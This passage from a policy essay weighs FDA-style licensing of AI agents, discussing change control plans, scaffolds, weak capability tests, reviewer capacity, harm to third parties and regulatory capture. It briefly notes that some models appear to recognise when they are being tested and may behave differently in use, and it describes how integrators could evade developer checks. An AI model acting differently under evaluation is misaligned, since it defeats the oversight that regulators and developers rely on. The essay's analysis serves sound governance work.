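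A regulator can avoid much of this problem by licensing something narrower. The coding agent in its closed workspace has a job that a reviewer can describe and test, though the model inside it does not. A licence could also focus on a few hazardous capabilities, such as breaking into computers, which would require experts on cyberattacks but not on music or games. Existing agencies would struggle to do this work separately, because an agent that can break into a hospital can probably break into a bank too. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* points out that the cyber tests in the June 2026 executive order could serve as the benchmark for a mandatory regime.

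In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that lawmakers can define dangerous properties well enough to base a law on them. They also reject thresholds based on training computation, partly because capability increasingly comes from scaffolds and from the computing power used to run a model. They would instead regulate the companies at the frontier, perhaps five to ten in the United States, which a law could identify by their annual spending on AI research. This would cover a developer's own scaffolds without anyone deciding when a change creates a new product, but it would miss a small integrator that builds a powerful scaffold around another company's model.

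The lack of an intended use is therefore a good reason not to license a frontier model for every purpose, since the regulator could not say what it had found to be safe. It is a much weaker reason not to license one configuration with ceilings on named hazards, though such a licence would cover only the hazards the regulator had thought to name. A flat ceiling also ignores benefits, which FDA would consider. An agent that finds security holes could be as useful to a hospital's engineers as to an attacker. The regulator could allow a higher ceiling for approved security teams, but someone would then have to check who they were.

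### Changes that nobody planned

Freyer and colleagues object that a plan covers only changes a manufacturer can foresee, so it excludes a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new patients. Manufacturers already avoid the cost of reassessment by selling devices with fixed models, even when they could have made the models adaptive.

*Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) raises harder questions about networks in which hospitals' agents learn from one another's work. A regulator would have to decide whether to authorise each hospital's agent or the network as a whole. The regulator would also need a way to validate reasoning that emerged from pooled experience without anyone designing it.

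However, a company can still apply for a new review if it wants to make a change outside its plan. Freyer and colleagues want to keep such plans and improve them. They ask for guidance on what evidence and monitoring a manufacturer needs for a change outside its plan, and on what should trigger a reassessment. They also support regulatory sandboxes, in which a company and a regulator test an adaptive system together for a limited time. These could show how far an agent drifts, but they are too small to authorise many products.

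A licence can also limit what an agent may do without listing every way it may change. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) argues that oversight of medical agents must cover the tools they may use, the actions that need a person's approval and the records they leave. Under such a licence, the coding agent would not need permission to learn a new way to fix bugs, but a firewall it cannot alter would still keep it off the internet.

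These limits control an agent's actions better than its knowledge. A closed workspace stops the coding agent from attacking a server, but the agent could still write an attack program for its user to run elsewhere. The objection still holds for an agent that freely rewrites its own scaffold, but it is much weaker for everyday changes a company can predict, such as adding another search tool.

### Tests that miss what a system can do

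Carpenter and Ezell regard the weakness of AI testing as one of the two greatest obstacles to FDA-style approval, along with the difficulty of enforcing the rules. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they can define liver damage and count cases among large numbers of patients. Nobody has comparable indicators for an AI catastrophe. Some possible events are known but have no reliable probability, and others may be events nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which included bad scenarios but none with a severe enough fall in house prices.

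Tests can also understate a known hazard, even with well-chosen prompts and scaffolds. Some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* concludes that a government certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security".

The illustrative plan's 59 trials, meant to show a success rate below 5%, allow for chance but not for poor testing. If the testers succeed only a third as often as a determined attacker would, they would succeed in about 1.7% of trials against an agent with a true rate of 5%, and ruling out that rate would take 179 failed attempts in a row. The company could run 179 trials, but it would have no good way of knowing whether to correct for a threefold or a tenfold difference.

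Even a poor test has some value, because one success proves that an agent has an ability. A testing requirement would therefore catch some dangerous systems that companies might otherwise release. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining such tests with trials in realistic settings, studies of what happens inside the model, and incident reports. They also note that drug regulation developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, so a regulator need not wait until the science is finished.

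Weak tests are a bigger problem for a change control plan than for an ordinary review. A reviewer who sees a strange result can ask questions before deciding, whereas a company with a plan releases the change once the score is low enough. Until tests improve, plans should cover a change only if the system would still score far below its ceiling and its permissions would limit the damage if the test were wrong.

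### Scaffolds that the regulator never sees

A programmer can write a scaffold on a laptop without buying special equipment or telling anyone. Selling a secret medicine is harder, partly because patients usually want an insurer to pay and insurers keep lists of what they cover. What anyone else can learn about a private scaffold depends largely on who runs the model:

| What the regulator might want to know or do | The developer hosts the model | Users run public weights |
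|---|---|---|
| Identify the model version | The developer has a record | Only the user knows |
| Read prompts, tool descriptions and tool results | The developer receives whatever the scaffold sends to the model | They stay on the user's computers |
| Count steps and parallel copies | The developer can count them for each account | Only the user knows, though a very large operation may need rented computers |
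| Check what a tool really does | The developer can make inferences from the messages | Only the user knows |
| Stop a dangerous system | The developer can close the account | Nobody can switch off every copy |

A licence for a hosted model could require the developer to check which tools a customer's scaffold describes to the model and compare them with the customer's licence. This would catch careless integrators and some dishonest ones. But messages to the model may contain private code or medical records, so the regulator would have to restrict what the developer could inspect and keep. An integrator could also evade the check by describing a full browser as a "search tool", or by dividing a job between two developers' models so that neither developer saw all of it.

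Once a developer releases the weights, the regulator loses most of this information and the means to stop misuse. The regulator will not learn much about scaffolds by tracking computing power either. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could follow it by tracking chips and energy and roughly predict what a new model could do. But a better scaffold may need no more computing power than the old one. The regulator would therefore have to make its main decision before the weights become public.

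Some people will hide their work. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies behave well partly because they want their next product approved. That incentive would also work on an integrator that wants to stay in business, but not on a criminal group. Work could also move to countries with weaker rules, though this is not inevitable. European drug regulation was once more lenient than American regulation, but it moved towards the stricter American standards.

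Developers can also use powerful agents without releasing them. In a news article reposted by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that many of the most worrying risks come from developers' internal use of their models, and that barriers to release would make outsiders wait longer to study those models. A licence could apply from first use instead of first sale, but the regulator would then need access to the developers' own operations.

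A licence could therefore work reasonably well for companies that openly sell agents built on hosted models. It would do little about private scaffolds around public weights. Extending the list of reportable changes would not help, because the people regulators most need to hear from would not report their changes.

### Too many changes to review

Thierer and Chilson observe that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasts model development cycles, which often last months, with the five to nine years that US authorities take to review the safety of a new aircraft. Aircraft are an extreme comparison, since the median 510(k) for an AI device in 2024 took 151 days. But even the 30 days that the executive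 order allows for voluntary review would be too long for a scaffold that changes weekly.

A change control plan is meant to solve this problem, but it would have to cover nearly every change. As a rough calculation, suppose 2,000 integrators each change their scaffolds once a week, making 104,000 changes a year. If plans covered 99% of them, the regulator would still have to review 1,040. If each review took one person ten weeks, the regulator would need about 230 reviewers for this work alone.

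By comparison, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, had completed about forty evaluations in total by May 2026, according to *The Vetting*, a newsletter post by thesynthesisai. The existing capacity is therefore far too small. The government could build more, since Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But salaries and the shortage of experts would be obstacles, and FDA's device centre has recently been losing staff while its workload grows.

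AEI and the R Street Institute also warn that compliance could favour large companies. The test runs might not cost much. AISI's long cyber tests cost about $10 a run, so 59 trials would cost about $590, and the 2,995 needed for a ceiling of 0.1% would cost about $30,000. Designing realistic tasks, keeping records and paying specialists would cost far more. If these came to $500,000 a year, they would take up 0.05% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion, but 25% at one with sales of $2 million.

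Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a firm of five people can build a scaffold as capable as a large company's. A better exemption would cover models that stay far below the ceiling even in strong scaffolds, whoever uses them. The regulator could also publish shared tests and approve common tools by class. Urgent security fixes would need a quick route, like the one in FDA's flowchart. With these measures, the burden might be acceptable for the most capable agents, but it would be hard to justify for every chatbot connected to a calendar.

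### Harm to people who never used the product

The FDA weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks, and both usually fall to the same patient. But a coding agent may give its customer cheaper software while enabling a cyberattack on a hospital that doesn't use it. The AI Now Institute notes a similar division in ordinary uses of AI, where an employer or bank chooses the system and a job applicant or borrower bears the consequences.

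One argument for approval regulation in *Certified Safe* (2024) is that the market gives companies too little reason to be careful, because developers and users receive most of the rewards while the largest risks are spread across whole populations. This is a strong argument for a licence, but it also means the regulator should not copy FDA's weighing of benefits and risks unchanged. Nuclear licensing, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also considers as a model, may be closer here, because people who live near a reactor face its risks whether or not they buy its electricity.

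The regulator would also have to consider the total risk from everything it licenses, because a risk that looks small in each application could be intolerable overall. If each of 1,000 licensed agents independently had a 0.1% chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in a year would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Device law relies partly on correcting mistakes later, and researchers disagree about how well this works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates FDA's powers of correction as strong, because the agency can order recalls and withdraw authorisations, but says that review before sale is stronger than monitoring afterwards. The AI Now Institute says FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers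 had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

A developer can withdraw a hosted agent much faster than surgeons can replace an implant, but withdrawal, like rollback, does not undo harm already done. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same problem for regulation that develops through trial and error, because the most severe harms may create conditions that are hard to escape.

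Monitoring and rollback cannot make up for a weak test when the harm is irreversible. The company would need to meet a stricter ceiling before release, start with a few customers and have a person approve each irreversible action. Some risk would remain, and if the regulator could not reduce it to an acceptable level, it would have to refuse the licence.

### Capture and arbitrary power

Thierer and Chilson warn that agencies tend to end up serving the industries they regulate. Today's leading AI companies could help write rules that their future competitors cannot afford to follow. The AI Now Institute favours much stronger regulation but shares this concern. It cites a 2022 estimate that company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work, and notes that the FDA negotiates those fees with the industry every five years. An AI regulator might face another conflict of interest, because it could have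 to rent computing power from the companies whose products it tests.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use a veto over releases to punish companies they dislike. Thierer adds a constitutional objection in the article reposted by Encode. US law generally forbids the government from requiring permission to speak, and some model output may count as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* replies that approval regulation would include enough procedural safeguards to be lawful even if the First Amendment protects language models. A licence that restricted cyberattack tools would also be easier to defend than one that judged a model's opinions.

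In July 2026, after the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable, the Cato Institute argued that informal control could be worse than a formal licence. It still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but acknowledges that an established process provides technical grounds for decisions, published reasons, appeals and congressional oversight. It wants Congress to create a regime limited to significant risks.

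Lawfare examines another arrangement, in which an industry body would write and enforce binding rules under a government supervisor. Companies could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Lawfare argues that every form of regulation risks being captured and producing stifling rules, and that careful design can limit both risks.

A change control plan would restrict a regulator's discretion. Once the regulator had agreed to a list of changes and tests, it could not easily block a listed update because an official disliked the company. Regulatory capture would remain a danger because the company drafts the plan and knows its product better than the reviewer does. The regulator could reduce it by publishing the ceilings and the reasons for its decisions, and by paying independent testers to repeat some of the company's tests.
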